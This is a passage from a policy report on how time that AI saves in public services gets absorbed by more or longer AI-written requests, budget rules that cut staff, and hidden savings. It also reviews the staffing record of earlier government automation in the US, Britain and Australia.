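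Even if AI raises pay in some occupations, civil servants are less likely to benefit because central limits apply to their pay rises. The closest parallel is therefore the Danish result, in which tasks change but pay and recorded hours do not.

### Why a quicker free service attracts more requests

Using a free service still takes time and effort. People have to learn the rules, fill in forms, collect documents and deal with officials. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses a simple model in which people submit a request when they expect the benefit to outweigh that time and effort. If a decision that took ten weeks now takes two, some people who would not have bothered before will apply.

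Schmitz and his co-authors cite research finding that a Boston app for requesting municipal services increased reports by 33%. The extra requests then use up the added capacity, much as a new lane on a motorway attracts more drivers. Otto and Donaghy call this the "M25 problem", after London's orbital motorway.

The comparison holds better for some services than others. A taxpayer files one return a year however fast the tax office works, and the number of children limits child benefit claims. Complaints, court claims and requests for information have no such limit.

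Where demand rises, much of the increase may come from people who were already entitled to the service but had given up on it. Serving them is a gain, but it isn't cheap, because an extra claim that takes the example office less than two hours to decide may lead to years of benefit payments. Schmitz and his co-authors note that many services budget for limited take-up, and that the Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up rates. Faster decisions could therefore save staff time and still raise total spending.

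### Requests that the public writes with AI

Demand can also rise even if the government changes nothing, because AI makes dealing with government easier and cheaper for the public too. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly describes how an AI agent could research and submit an appeal over a council tax band with one click, for about 12p.

Schmitz and his co-authors define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. Their definition of an agent includes the chatbots most people use. To find cases, they searched 13 domains of government, such as health, tax and justice, in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search listed 2,288 services that might be affected. Language models then gathered and reviewed evidence on each service, and Schmitz checked the cases they recommended including or removing.

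A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make it easier to submit requests to the service.
- There was evidence that the pattern of requests had changed.
- The government body itself, or another reputable source, had attributed the change to AI.

The 84 cases that passed come from 11 of the 12 countries and make up fewer than one in 25 of the services the model had listed. Officials themselves pointed to AI in 58 of them. In 87% of cases, people had used AI to write polished, legal-sounding text, but almost everywhere they still handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims.

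This method can't show how common flooding is, since the researchers looked only for positive cases. It also can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT existed. The third condition excludes surges that nobody blamed on AI and includes any that officials blamed on AI by mistake. Text may dominate the cases partly because officials can easily recognise long letters in a chatbot's style, while a short online form looks the same whoever filled it in.

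The researchers reply that any other explanation would require officials and outside observers in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the observers were not entirely independent, because they had all been reading about AI. An office with a growing backlog may also prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own delays. The cases are good evidence that flooding occurs in some services, but they don't show its scale.

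Longer requests can use up saved time just as additional ones can. Schmitz and his co-authors classed 60% of their cases as increases in number, 90% as increases in complexity, and half as both. Some letters to the German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long. If longer claims used up the example office's gain, its records would show the same staff deciding the same number of claims, and a reviewer might conclude that the software had never worked.

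So far the strain has been moderate, and the researchers do not expect services to collapse. In 21 cases, governments responded by adopting their own AI tools, for example to analyse many public comments. Some of the time that AI saves officials is therefore spent handling text that AI wrote. In 14 cases, governments made it harder to submit requests, which is quicker to arrange than introducing AI tools but tends to deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

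### When saved time replaces unpaid overtime

Saved time can also shorten the working week without any change of contract. A teacher or an official with a 37-hour contract might work 43 hours and get no pay for the other six. An AI tool that saves 6% of the hours worked would bring the week down to about 40.4 hours. As with the Korean workers, the finance department would see no productivity gain. If the overtime were paid, the same change would produce a cashable saving.

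Saved time is most likely to become shorter hours when the work has a natural end. A teacher who finishes marking 30 essays can stop, and so can a doctor who has written up the day's patients. Otto and Donaghy mention that the British health department is experimenting with tools that transcribe and analyse patient notes in GP surgeries. A GP who used to finish the notes in the evening could go home earlier, unless the surgery filled the time with more patients. In a ministry, the next request is usually waiting, so it is harder to turn saved time into a shorter day.

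The Copilot trials offer only hints that this happens. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions said getting things done more quickly had a "massive impact" on their work-life balance. In the cross-government trial, staff in lower grades reported larger work-life balance benefits than the most senior officials did. Neither result measures overtime, and even the Department for Work and Pensions trial, which had a comparison group, did not compare total hours.

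The American evidence points the other way. The diaries show longer working days in occupations exposed to AI, and staff at the technology company let work spread into more of their day. The Tony Blair Institute's assumption that nurses and teachers would use some of the saved time to cut unpaid overtime is plausible but untested. It would probably hold only where limits on caseloads or class sizes stopped new work from filling the saved time.

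### Waste or better service?

On one view, absorbed time wastes public money. Taxpayers have paid for the software and the hours, and nobody has compared the possible uses of the time saved. An extra strategy paper in one department may be worth less than a shorter queue in another, but officials with spare minutes can only use them on work within their reach. Otto and Donaghy list extra capacity filling up with additional work as one way automation can fail to give taxpayers better value. A finance ministry that shares this view may cut budgets in advance, so that departments must find the savings.

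The opposite view is that staff put the time into work their offices had been neglecting, and that budgets do not record clearer letters or more careful decisions. Some slack also helps a service cope with a sudden rise in requests. Reform takes time too. Among FDA members who had not used AI to improve how their team worked, 30% said they had no time to do so.

Otto and Donaghy lean towards this second view, although they want governments to decide how to reinvest the time. They argue that productivity usually dips during a digital overhaul before it rises, and that cutting staff too early leaves the remaining staff too busy to finish the overhaul. They therefore think a government should accept higher costs at first and reduce them once the new systems are stable. The union that supported their research has an interest in delaying job cuts, but their argument doesn't rule out cuts.

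Neither side can prove its case from the trials, which mostly recorded what staff thought of their own work. At the Department for Work and Pensions, Copilot users rated their satisfaction with the quality of their work about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. Error rates, successful appeals and waiting times would be better evidence. Frontline offices could track all three, but the department gave licences only to head-office staff, whose work can rarely be measured in these ways.

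Otto and Donaghy propose a compromise in which departments keep a capped share of their productivity gains from AI and reinvest it in their workforce. Departments could keep only gains they had measured, and few can reliably measure time saved in scattered minutes.

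## How do budget rules turn savings into fewer staff?

Finance ministries rarely wait for departments to measure the time they save before cutting their budgets. An office with less money has to leave posts empty, even if no one knows how the saved time was used. But if managers can't make the saved time add up to whole posts, the remaining staff have more to do or the public waits longer.

### Four steps to a removed post

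Suppose the benefits office's 1,000 staff work in 125 teams of eight. An AI assistant that saves 6% of everyone's time frees a little under half a post in each team. No team can spare a person, although together they have 60 posts' worth of free time. So before managers can cut posts, they have to pool the work, letting any official take any claim from a single queue. This is fairly easy with standard claims and much harder with policy advice, where an expert on fisheries can't cover for an expert on pensions.

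Next, they have to redesign the process. If every claim goes from a clerk to a caseworker to a supervisor, a faster caseworker doesn't shorten the other two steps. Managers might merge the first two jobs, or have supervisors check a sample of claims instead of all of them.

The third step is to leave a vacancy unfilled. In a separate team of eight, one departure removes 12.5% of capacity, about twice what the assistant saved. In a pooled office of 1,000, it removes 0.1%, which the others can easily cover. A government can speed this up by paying people to leave. The first allocations from Britain's £3.25 billion "transformation fund", launched in spring 2025, went to both AI projects and voluntary redundancy schemes, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury seeks technical efficiencies of ‘at least 1% a year’ from departments*.

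Finally, the finance team has to take the post out of the budget. Until then, managers can spend its salary on overtime, agency workers or a different post. HM Treasury tracks savings on a scale from 0, for a basic idea, to 5, when actual spending reflects the saving, so an office with 60 empty posts and an unchanged budget hasn't reached 5.

An AI agent makes most of these steps easier. The agent in the earlier example, which completed three in ten claims, would free about 262 posts' worth of time, and managers could close whole teams instead of combining small time savings from everyone. Even if the agent handled only easy claims and the saving fell to 11%, it would free about 110 posts in one place. Its log of closed claims would also help the office meet HM Treasury's requirement that an impartial third party be able to verify a saving.

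Bolton and Ainsley (2026) argue in *Government may need to rethink its search area in the hunt for AI savings* that automating contact with the public delivers less than departments expect, and that savings are more likely in back-office work. One reason may be that a chatbot can answer a claimant's question, but staff still have to decide the claim. Bolton and Ainsley both work for Baringa, a consultancy that advises government.

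### Automatic cuts in Australia and Sweden

Since 1987–88 the Australian government has taken an "efficiency dividend" from most of its agencies. Each year it adjusts their running-cost funding for pay and prices, then deducts a percentage:

next year's funding = this year's funding × (1 + indexation) × (1 − dividend rate)

The dividend began at 1.25%. Governments have raised it when they needed money and later lowered it, and the standard rate in recent years has been 1%. Some bodies are exempt. The Department of Finance's *Exemptions from the annual ongoing efficiency dividend (ED)* lists the Australian Broadcasting Corporation as fully exempt since the dividend began, apart from 1996–97.

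Each year, Sweden's government raises the pay part of agencies' funding in line with private-sector salaries, minus a "productivity deduction" equal to the average productivity growth of private services over the previous ten years. If that growth averaged 1.2% a year, the deduction would be 1.2%.

Under the Swedish formula, AI can shrink an agency's budget even if the agency never uses it. If AI added one percentage point to productivity growth in private services for a single year, the ten-year average, and therefore the deduction, would be 0.1 points higher in each of the next ten years. By the end of the ten years, every agency covered by the formula would have lost about 1% of its pay funding.

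Fackförbundet ST, a union for Swedish state employees, wants to abolish the deduction. In *Urholkad stat* (2022), it cites rising stress and skill shortages in the country's 343 state agencies and argues that each agency should become more efficient in ways that suit its own circumstances. The union is an interested party, but a flat deduction does treat an agency that processes forms the same way as one that inspects prisons.

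To see how a yearly cut builds up, suppose the benefits office has a budget of AU$130 million, enough for 1,000 posts at AU$130,000 each. Each year the government raises the budget to fully cover rising pay and prices, then cuts it by 1%. The number of claims stays the same.

| Year | Budget (AU$ million) | Posts it pays for | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130.0 | 1,000 | 120.0 |
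| 1 | 128.7 | 990 | 118.8 |
| 2 | 127.4 | 980 | 117.6 |
| 3 | 126.1 | 970 | 116.4 |
| 4 | 124.9 | 961 | 115.3 |
| 5 | 123.6 | 951 | 114.1 |

Each cut applies to what remains after the previous one, so five annual cuts of 1% total 4.9%. The office loses 49 posts, and the remaining staff must decide each claim about six minutes faster. At 2.5% a year, it would lose 119 posts. The AI assistant's 6% saving, before software costs, would cover about six years of cuts at 1%, or less than two and a half years at 2.5%.

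Real offices may lose more posts. If rent and contracts take a fifth of the budget and managers can't reduce them, the whole cut falls on staff and the office loses 61 posts. If the adjustment for pay and prices is also smaller than actual pay rises, the number is higher still.

Yet the Australian Public Service has grown by about 25% since June 2022 while the dividend was in force, according to MacroBusiness' *Labor has lost control of public service spending* (2026), an opinion article critical of the growth. The dividend reduces the money agencies receive for existing work, but ministers can still fund new programmes or hire permanent staff in place of contractors. An automatic cut can therefore remove posts from an office that has saved time even as the total workforce grows.

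### Running-cost targets and caps on posts

A running-cost target sets how much departments must cut and leaves them to choose how. In 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Britain's chancellor, asked departments to cut their administrative budgets by 15% by 2029–30. That would save £2.2 billion a year, which she promised to frontline services, according to GB News' *EXPOSED*. At that year's spending review, departments agreed to an overall cut of 16%.

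A target like this lets managers cut spending on buildings or consultants before they cut staff. The transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, said the government had set no headcount target alongside it. But running costs are largely pay, and the Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated that meeting the target could take around 40,000 job cuts (Markson, 2026, *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates*).

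The target covers the part of government where AI assistants are most useful, such as policy, finance and human resources. Managers there also find it hardest to show that output hasn't fallen on a smaller budget. The IFS notes that administration made up only 2.0% of departmental spending in 2024–25. It warns that cuts to central IT or procurement could easily hold back frontline services, and that near-identical cuts across departments make little sense. A department with many routine tasks might meet its target with AI, while one made up mostly of specialists would have to drop some work.

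A cap on posts limits the number of staff rather than spending. Boris Johnson's government wanted to cut 91,000 civil service jobs, a target that Rishi Sunak dropped, according to the Institute for Government's *Cutting the civil service* (2022). The think tank recommends targeting "pounds not people". Under a headcount target, a junior clerk's departure counts as much as a director's, and the easiest way to lower the number is to stop hiring and wait for staff to leave. Those who leave are then the people who can most easily find other jobs, whom the Institute for Government describes as talented, cheap, younger and mobile.

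A cap on staff numbers also doesn't cut the budget, so a department that has lost 60 posts can hire contractors to do the work, which HM Treasury says is usually more expensive. A hiring freeze doesn't make the workforce permanently smaller either, because freezes rarely last several years, as the Institute for Government points out. If AI has not reduced the work by the time a freeze ends, managers will want their posts back.

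### What Britain counted in 2025–26

Britain now expects every department to make efficiency gains of at least 1% a year. Departments agree individual targets, publish plans and report what they have achieved, so the requirement is not a uniform deduction like the Australian dividend. But HM Treasury warns that a budget may already assume the planned savings, so a department that fails to make them could overspend.

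The IFS estimates that if the government achieved only half of its planned productivity gains by 2028–29, it would need another £9 billion that year to keep public services at the planned level. Harvey-Rich, in *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*, argues that the government should deliver its existing plans before looking for more savings.

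In October 2026 the Treasury published its first results under these definitions. Departments reported £16 billion for 2025–26, or 4.1% of their day-to-day budgets, about twice the 2% target. Of this, £9.2 billion was "efficiencies" and £7.2 billion was "savings". HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) defines an efficiency as spending less for the same or greater output, or getting more output for the same spending. Savings are other reductions in planned spending, such as those from policy changes or lower demand.

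The distinction between efficiencies and savings matters a great deal for some departments. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government reported the highest total as a share of its budget (15.7%), but £588 million of that was savings and only £7 million was efficiencies. The health department accounted for £6.4 billion of the £9.2 billion in efficiencies, so the national figure largely reflects the health service.

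| Category | Efficiencies in 2025–26 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and service redesign | £2,590 million | Simpler processes, prevention, case management |
| Other | £2,398 million | Amounts without a breakdown, mostly from the health service |
| Workforce and organisation | £1,934 million | Headcount cuts, pay restraint, productivity improvements |
| Markets and competition | £1,364 million | Better contracts, lower unit costs |
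| Estates and condition | £539 million | Fewer or better-used buildings |
| Technology and digital transformation | £366 million | Automation, online services, retiring old systems |

The £1.9 billion workforce figure is not a reliable measure of the value of posts removed, because it covers pay restraint, and part of it may have come from smaller pay rises for the same number of people. The small technology figure is also a poor guide to AI's contribution. The technology examples include £26 million that the tax authority, HMRC, saved by cutting back on IT licences and hosting and by retiring old systems, which need not have involved AI or job cuts.

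The categories also overlap. If the example office used an AI agent to remove 60 posts, it could file the saving under workforce as a headcount cut, under technology as automation, or under service redesign as better case management. Departments may assign an efficiency to more than one category. Yet the published amounts add up to the total, so someone must have put each saving in one category or split it between several. Two departments with the same AI project could therefore classify its savings differently.

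Departments supplied the figures, and the Treasury checked them with departmental finance teams. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, did not check them. Each department compares its actual spending with a baseline, its estimate of what it would have spent without the change. If the baseline is too high, the efficiency saving looks larger than it is.

Earlier figures had more scrutiny. A government witness told a House of Commons committee that auditors had checked savings of £4.4 billion for 2021–22, of which £3.4 billion were cashable. Those savings came from specialist functions such as procurement, so the total isn't comparable with the latest one. The latest breakdown doesn't separate cashable from non-cashable amounts, so it doesn't show how much money departments could take out of their budgets. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its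 impressive savings and efficiencies figures* calls on the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did.

From 2026–27, large British departments will report their efficiencies in their annual reports. *Efficiency reporting* (2025), a paper for the Financial Reporting Advisory Board, proposed that they either comply or explain why not, and that smaller bodies be exempt.

### Why an agency might hide a saving

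Suppose the manager of the benefits office finds that AI has saved 6% of staff time, worth AU$7.8 million a year. If the manager reports this and the finance ministry cuts the budget by the same amount, the office gains nothing from a difficult reorganisation and starts the next year with less room to absorb a surge in claims. If the manager says nothing, the office can clear its backlog or keep the spare time to help it meet the next round of cuts. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good performance this year raises next year's target.

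A fixed automatic cut gives managers less reason to hide savings, since the office loses the same 1% whether it reports a saving or not. Over five years, the AI tool would save staff time worth AU$39 million. Under the 1% dividend, the treasury would take AU$19.2 million of that. The office could keep the other AU$19.8 million, less about AU$3.2 million for software, and use it for better service or shorter hours. But managers would again have reason to hide savings if they expected the government to raise the rate for agencies that seem to be coping.

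The best-known theory of why agencies guard their budgets comes from the economist William Niskanen, in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). Niskanen assumed that senior officials want larger budgets because pay, prestige and influence tend to grow with them. Only the agency knows what its work costs, so it can make the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a certain output for a certain budget.

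Suppose, for example, that the legislature values the first unit of a service at £100 and each further unit at £1 less than the one before. Each unit costs £60 to produce. The best output is 40 units, where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. But the agency can keep expanding until the total value barely covers the total cost, so it produces 80 units, twice the best output, on a budget of £4,800.

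On this theory, if AI cuts the cost of a unit by 6%, to £56.40, the agency can expand to about 87 units and its budget rises to around £4,918. The whole gain goes to expanding the service, and the finance ministry pays slightly more than before.

The result is different when a unit costs only £40. The legislature wants no more than 100 units and would pay up to £5,000 for them, but the agency needs only £4,000 to produce them. A 6% saving adds £240 to the £1,000 the agency already has to spare, without changing its budget or output. Finance ministries worry about hidden savings like this one.

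Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in 1974 to the idea that officials want the largest possible budget. They argued that managers care more about the discretionary part, the difference between what they receive and the least they need to do the work. Niskanen later accepted this change. The change strengthens the case that officials will hide AI savings, because even a manager who doesn't want to run a larger agency likes to have money to spare.

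The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued instead, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), that senior officials gain little from budgets that mostly pass through to claimants or contractors, and that they may prefer a small office with interesting policy work to a large one full of routine cases. Such officials might welcome AI agents that replace caseworkers. The caseworkers and their direct managers, who know how long a task takes, would then be the ones with a motive to keep quiet about time saved.

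Legislatures and finance ministries also have more power than Niskanen's model assumes. They can compare similar agencies, send in auditors or, as Australia does, impose a cut without knowing the true costs. Growth in a public service does not prove that officials have got their way, because elected ministers often choose it.

### Letting agencies keep part of the gain

One remedy is to let the agency keep some of what it saves. HM Treasury's rules allow this in principle, since departments can reinvest or return the money from a cashable saving. The NHS has a clearer promise from the Treasury minister James Murray, who says in a written answer to Parliament, *Government Departments* (Murray, 2025), that its efficiencies and savings will go back into patient care. A hospital manager who reports a saving can therefore expect patients to benefit, although not necessarily those at the same hospital.

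The best evidence on such rules concerns unspent money, which many governments reclaim at the end of the year. The American economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the financial year as in an average week, and that the IT projects they bought at year end had lower quality ratings. They found no such drop in quality at the Justice Department, which could carry over some of its IT money.

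Britain tried this on a larger scale from the late 1990s, when a scheme called end-year flexibility let departments carry unspent money forward. By 2010 they had built up rights to about £20 billion, which the Treasury cancelled when it abolished the scheme as it tried to reduce the deficit. Departments that had saved lost money they could have spent earlier. A department offered a similar deal for AI savings today has reason to wonder how long it would last.

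These cases are an imperfect guide to AI, because unspent money appears in the accounts but saved time doesn't until a post is left empty. A rule that lets agencies keep a share of cashable savings would reward managers for removing posts but not for using the saved time well with the same staff. To avoid that bias, the finance ministry would also have to recognise non-cashable gains.

### Why a shorter week earns no credit

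HM Treasury's method, which compares actual costs with a baseline, gives very different results for the three main uses of the example office's 6% saving.

| Use of the saving | Spending before software (AU$ million) | Claims a week | Efficiency after software costs (AU$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer staff | 122.2 | 18,500 | 7.2 |
| Service expansion | 130.0 | 19,681 | 7.7 |
| Shorter hours | 130.0 | 18,500 | −0.6 |

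The office gets credit for expanding service because it would have needed AU$138.3 million to decide 19,681 claims in the old way. If it shortens hours instead, its accounts show a small loss, because it spends the same on pay, decides the same number of claims and has bought software. The accounts don't include the 2,220 hours a week that staff gain.

The office is more productive by the Treasury's definition, since it now produces 6.4% more per hour worked. But the framework counts productivity only where someone can express it in money, and shorter hours save no money if pay stays the same.

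A shorter week could still produce a cashable saving if fewer people resigned or fell ill and the office therefore spent less on recruitment and agency workers. Happier staff might count as a qualitative benefit, which the Treasury wants departments to report but leaves outside the framework.

Yearly cuts also make the shorter week harder to reach. If the office's budget shrinks by 1% a year for five years, the time saving it needs for a 32-hour week rises from 13.5% to 17.8%, nearly three times the saving the assistant provides.

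## What did earlier automation do to government jobs?

Governments were automating office work long before generative AI, and several promised large staff savings before the new systems were running. This section draws on audit reports and staff statistics from the years that followed. In every case, the full-time working week stayed the same length.

### Social Security cut staff before the software was ready

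The US Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits. By the end of the 1970s its computers were close to collapse, and in 1982 it began a five-year, $479 million plan to modernise them. In 1985, at the direction of the White House budget office, it also set out to cut 17,006 full-time equivalent posts by 1990, about 21% of its staff.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly reviewed the cuts. GAO (1986) reported that the largest saving, 5,325 posts, depended on a new system for benefit claims. Staff who interviewed claimants wrote the answers on paper forms, and technicians typed them into a computer. With the new system, interviewers would type in the answers themselves, and most of the technicians' jobs would disappear. The agency expected the other savings to come from smaller projects, such as simplifying procedures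 and trimming support teams.

By 1987 the Social Security Administration (SSA) had spent over $400 million and was three years behind in defining what its basic software should do, according to GAO's *SSA's Modernization Efforts Need Redirection* (1987). In early tests at two offices, the claims system cut technicians' workload by about 40%. Interviewers' time per claim, however, fell 24% in Baltimore but rose 18% in York, Pennsylvania. One official thought the whole process might take longer, because interviewers now had to type as well.

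The Social Security Administration cut staff on schedule even though changes to its computer systems saved less work than planned. In 1985 they saved 345 work-years (years of full-time work), compared with 611 in the budget. The agency could still shrink that year because some of the work it had expected never arrived. It had budgeted 1,483 work-years for questions about a new tax on benefits, for example, but needed only 452. Managers reached the full target by not replacing people who left. GAO's *Social Security Downsizing* (1991) puts the saving from the cuts at $1.9 billion over six years, but attrition had left some offices much shorter of staff than others.

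Service held up at first. In GAO's *Staff Reductions and Service Quality* (1988), 12 of 20 performance indicators had improved over the previous year, and 87% of clients surveyed rated the service good or very good. The main exception was appeals, where a hearing took an average of 222 days by February 1988, 50 days longer than in 1986. GAO could not tell whether the staff cuts had caused any of these changes.

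Service got worse when the workload grew. Between 1990 and 1993, disability claims rose from 1.7 million to 2.5 million a year, while the Social Security Administration had about 63,000 employees, down from almost 80,000 in 1984. *The Social Security Administration's Decentralized Computer Strategy* (1994), from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the average disability claim took 128 days, up from 87, and that 725,000 cases were waiting. On the busiest days, up to three-quarters of calls to the free telephone line got a busy signal.

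To keep up with new claims, the agency put off checking whether existing claimants were still entitled to their benefits. It did 58,000 of these reviews in 1992, although more than a million people were due for one by mid-1993. Its actuaries estimated that the missed reviews would cost the benefit funds $1.4 billion, nearly three-quarters of what the staff cuts had saved. Claims had also risen 47%, and even the old workforce might have fallen behind, so the cuts are only part of the explanation.

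The Social Security Administration never restored most of the posts it had lost. It asked for more staff in its 1992 budget, but GAO found that it had no standard times for its work and so could not show how many people it needed. Its staff grew by about 7,000 between 2007 and 2010, but that gain was gone by 2023, according to a table in Social Security News' *Annual Statistical Supplement Issued* (2023). The agency then lost another 13% of its staff in the year to January 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (Romig and O'Connor, 2026).

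The full-time working week at the Social Security Administration did not change. In 1986 a full-time year there was 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026) gives the same figure.

### Faster mail sorting and more postal workers

In 1982 the US Postal Service began installing machines that read the address on an envelope and sprayed on a barcode so that other machines could sort the letter. A clerk sorted about 600 letters an hour by hand, and one of the new machines could process more than 30,000. The Postal Service put the cost of sorting a thousand letters at $42 by hand and $3 by automation.

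In 1990 the US Postal Service forecast that automation would save about 100,000 work-years by 1995, with less than half of the savings coming from a smaller workforce. In a 1992 version of the forecast, which also counted some other cost-cutting programmes, 48,143 work-years would come from reducing the workforce and 52,742 from avoiding the extra staff otherwise needed as mail volumes grew.

GAO's *Automation Is Taking Longer and Producing Less Than Expected* (1995) found that the Postal Service's total work-years had increased. Even manual letter sorting, which the machines should have reduced, took 5.3% more work in 1993 and 2.9% more in 1994. The machines rejected about half the letters, often because of how they were addressed or how the envelope was designed. Letter carriers were supposed to save two hours a day in the office by receiving their mail in delivery order. On a third of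 the routes that got presorted letters, carriers sorted the letters again by hand, partly because they did not trust the machines.

Postal managers planned to use the time carriers saved to lengthen their routes, so that fewer carriers could cover the same addresses. But many offices received too few presorted letters to justify redrawing routes. Managers of the example office had the same problem because the minutes saved there were scattered.

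Postal officials blamed the growth in mail for the extra staff. GAO was not convinced, because the 1990 plan had already assumed that mail would grow 1.7% a year, and it actually grew 1.9%. In 1991, mail volume fell but total working hours still rose.

Labour agreements help to explain why work hours did not fall along with mail volume. According to GAO's *Automation Is Restraining But Not Reducing Costs* (1992), about 80% of postal employees were guaranteed full-time work. At larger post offices, at least 90% of staff had to work full time on fixed eight-hour schedules until 1991, when an arbitration panel lowered the minimum to 80% for clerks and 88% for carriers. Managers therefore had few part-timers whose hours they could cut on quiet days.

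The same panel let the Postal Service hire temporary staff for jobs that the machines would later remove. In 1993, however, the Postal Service agreed with the clerks' union to limit the number of temporary staff, and permanent employment rose sharply. The Postal Service also wanted contractors to type in the addresses that machines could not read, but an arbitrator ruled that it had to offer those jobs to its own employees first (GAO 1995).

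In 1991 automation cut about 3,600 work-years from mail sorting and delivery, worth $138 million, while higher wages and benefits for the people doing that work cost an extra $627 million. Carriers and clerks would probably have had a pay rise without the machines, so the whole increase should not be counted as their share of the gain.

Counts of permanent staff also exaggerated the savings. In the two years after hiring slowed in 1989, the Postal Service lost 34,000 permanent employees, but extra overtime and temporary work replaced the equivalent of 18,000 of them. A 1992 restructuring, separate from automation, then cost over $1 billion. By February 1993 the total workforce, including overtime, was only about 7,300 smaller, according to GAO (1993). Service problems followed, and managers began to hire again. The U.S. Postal Service's *Number of Postal Employees Since 1926* shows how fully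 staffing recovered.

| Year | Permanent postal employees |
|---|---|
| 1989 | 777,715 |
| 1993 | 691,723 |
| 1999 | 797,795 |
| 2014 | 488,300 |
| 2025 | 531,261 |

The Postal Service cut more staff when mail volume fell than when its machines got faster. The large fall in staff after 1999 came as email and online payments replaced letters. GAO had warned in 1995 that the business mail best suited to the machines was also the most likely to move online.

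Some of the sorting work had moved to customers. In 1993 companies that sent mail in bulk put barcodes on 30 billion letters, as many as the Postal Service barcoded itself. They received lower postage rates in return, whereas citizens usually aren't paid for work that governments pass to them.

In 1991 the Postal Service delivered almost twice as much mail as 20 years earlier with only 10% more employees. Much of that productivity gain came from older sorting machines and from customers who sorted their own mail, and it went mainly into carrying more letters.

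### Britain's benefit computers and the staff it never hired

In 1982 the British government announced the Operational Strategy, a programme to computerise the social security system. The first forecast was that it would save about 25,000 posts, according to an answer in Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. The forecast fell to around 16,000 by 1987 (Hansard, 1987), then rose to 21,000 by 1989.

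All these figures came from the department running the programme. The National Audit Office published *Department of Social Security* in January 1989, two and a half years before the last local offices were due to receive the system. Its auditors could examine the plans and early spending, but could not yet count the posts saved.

Ministers counted staff they had avoided hiring as savings. In December 1989 a minister told Parliament that without computers the department would have needed 4,000 more staff that year, at a cost of £42 million (Hansard, 1989). A department can make such a saving while its headcount stays the same or grows. In 1982 an MP had asked why government staff numbers had risen despite all the new computers. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, replied that they had fallen by 9% since her government took office (Hansard, 1982), but that figure included cuts unrelated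 to computers.

The forecasts are roughly consistent. At £10,500 a post, the cost implied by the minister's answer, cutting 21,000 posts would save about £220 million a year. Subtracting £45 million for running the system leaves £175 million, close to the £150 million a year that the government expected by 1995. But the programme cost £1.7 billion (Hansard, 1990), so savings of £150 million a year would have taken more than 11 years to pay for it.

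Later staff numbers could not have shown whether the forecast was right, because unemployment rose from about 1.6 million in 1990 to almost 3 million by early 1993. This brought in many more claims just as the last offices were getting used to the system, so any staff the computers had freed would have had new work to do.

Ministers wanted to use the gain for quicker decisions, fewer payment errors, a smaller staff and more satisfying jobs, but did not list shorter hours (Hansard, 1991). Computers also allowed the department to move benefit work out of London to places where it could recruit and keep staff more easily.

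### Gershon's cuts and the online tax return

Britain's next big programme set a target for cutting posts first and left departments to find the technology. *Releasing resources to the front line* (Gershon, 2004), a review by the head of the government's procurement office, proposed annual efficiency gains of over £20 billion and a cut of more than 84,000 posts. The official target was 84,150 posts by April 2008. Of these, 13,550 were to move to frontline services (Hansard, 2004), so the planned net cut was 70,600.

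The civil service had 554,000 staff at the time. Their union estimated that up to 200,000 of them went on strike for a day in November 2004, according to Eurofound's *Civil servants strike over proposed job cuts* (2004). Public Finance's *Civil service pays price for efficiency savings* quotes the IFS as saying there would already have been 45,000 fewer civil servants if the government had met its 2002 plans.

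According to Public Finance's *Are government cost cuts really up to speed* (2005), departments reported their own progress, and the government resisted independent checks in the programme's early stages. The National Audit Office (2006) pointed out that the programme's target left out most investment costs and included non-cashable gains. Its next report, *The Efficiency Programme* (2007), put the net cut so far at 45,551 posts and warned that some of the reported gains carried a significant risk of inaccuracy.

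By the end of 2007 departments had exceeded the target. HM Treasury (2008) reported a gross cut of more than 90,000 posts, including over 12,600 moved to frontline work. Removing posts was easier than releasing money. About half of the reported gains were cashable, whereas Gershon had expected more than 60%.

The tax authority, HMRC, kept cutting staff after the programme ended because it expected taxpayers to use its online services instead of phoning or writing. According to the National Audit Office's *The quality of service for personal taxpayers* (2016), HMRC reduced its personal tax staff from 26,000 to 15,000 between 2010–11 and 2014–15, but people still phoned, and average waiting times tripled. The auditors estimated that for every £1 HMRC saved on its phone service, callers lost £4 in time and call charges.

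HMRC then took on about 2,400 staff for its phone lines, and service recovered. In 2024 the government announced that it would hire another 5,000 people to check whether taxpayers were paying what they owed. The new staff mostly do different work from those who left, so online filing did remove jobs, but HMRC had cut more staff than online filing had replaced.

Online filing also moved data entry from officials to taxpayers. By January 2016, about nine in ten people who filed a self-assessment return did so online. Many find this more convenient than paper, and the software catches arithmetic mistakes. But HMRC's efficiency figures leave out the time taxpayers spend on confusing forms, because that time costs HMRC nothing.

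The wider UK civil service followed the same pattern as the US Postal Service. The National Audit Office recorded a fall from 492,000 staff in March 2010 to 405,000 in December 2014. Staffing reached a low of about 384,000 in 2016, then climbed above 500,000 by 2024 as departments hired for Brexit and the pandemic. Most of those hires had little to do with failed automation. The standard full-time week outside London stayed at 37 hours throughout.

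### Robodebt: an average in place of a payslip

In the cases so far, computers did the typing and sorting, and officials still made the difficult decisions. But Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took officials out of deciding whether people owed the government money.

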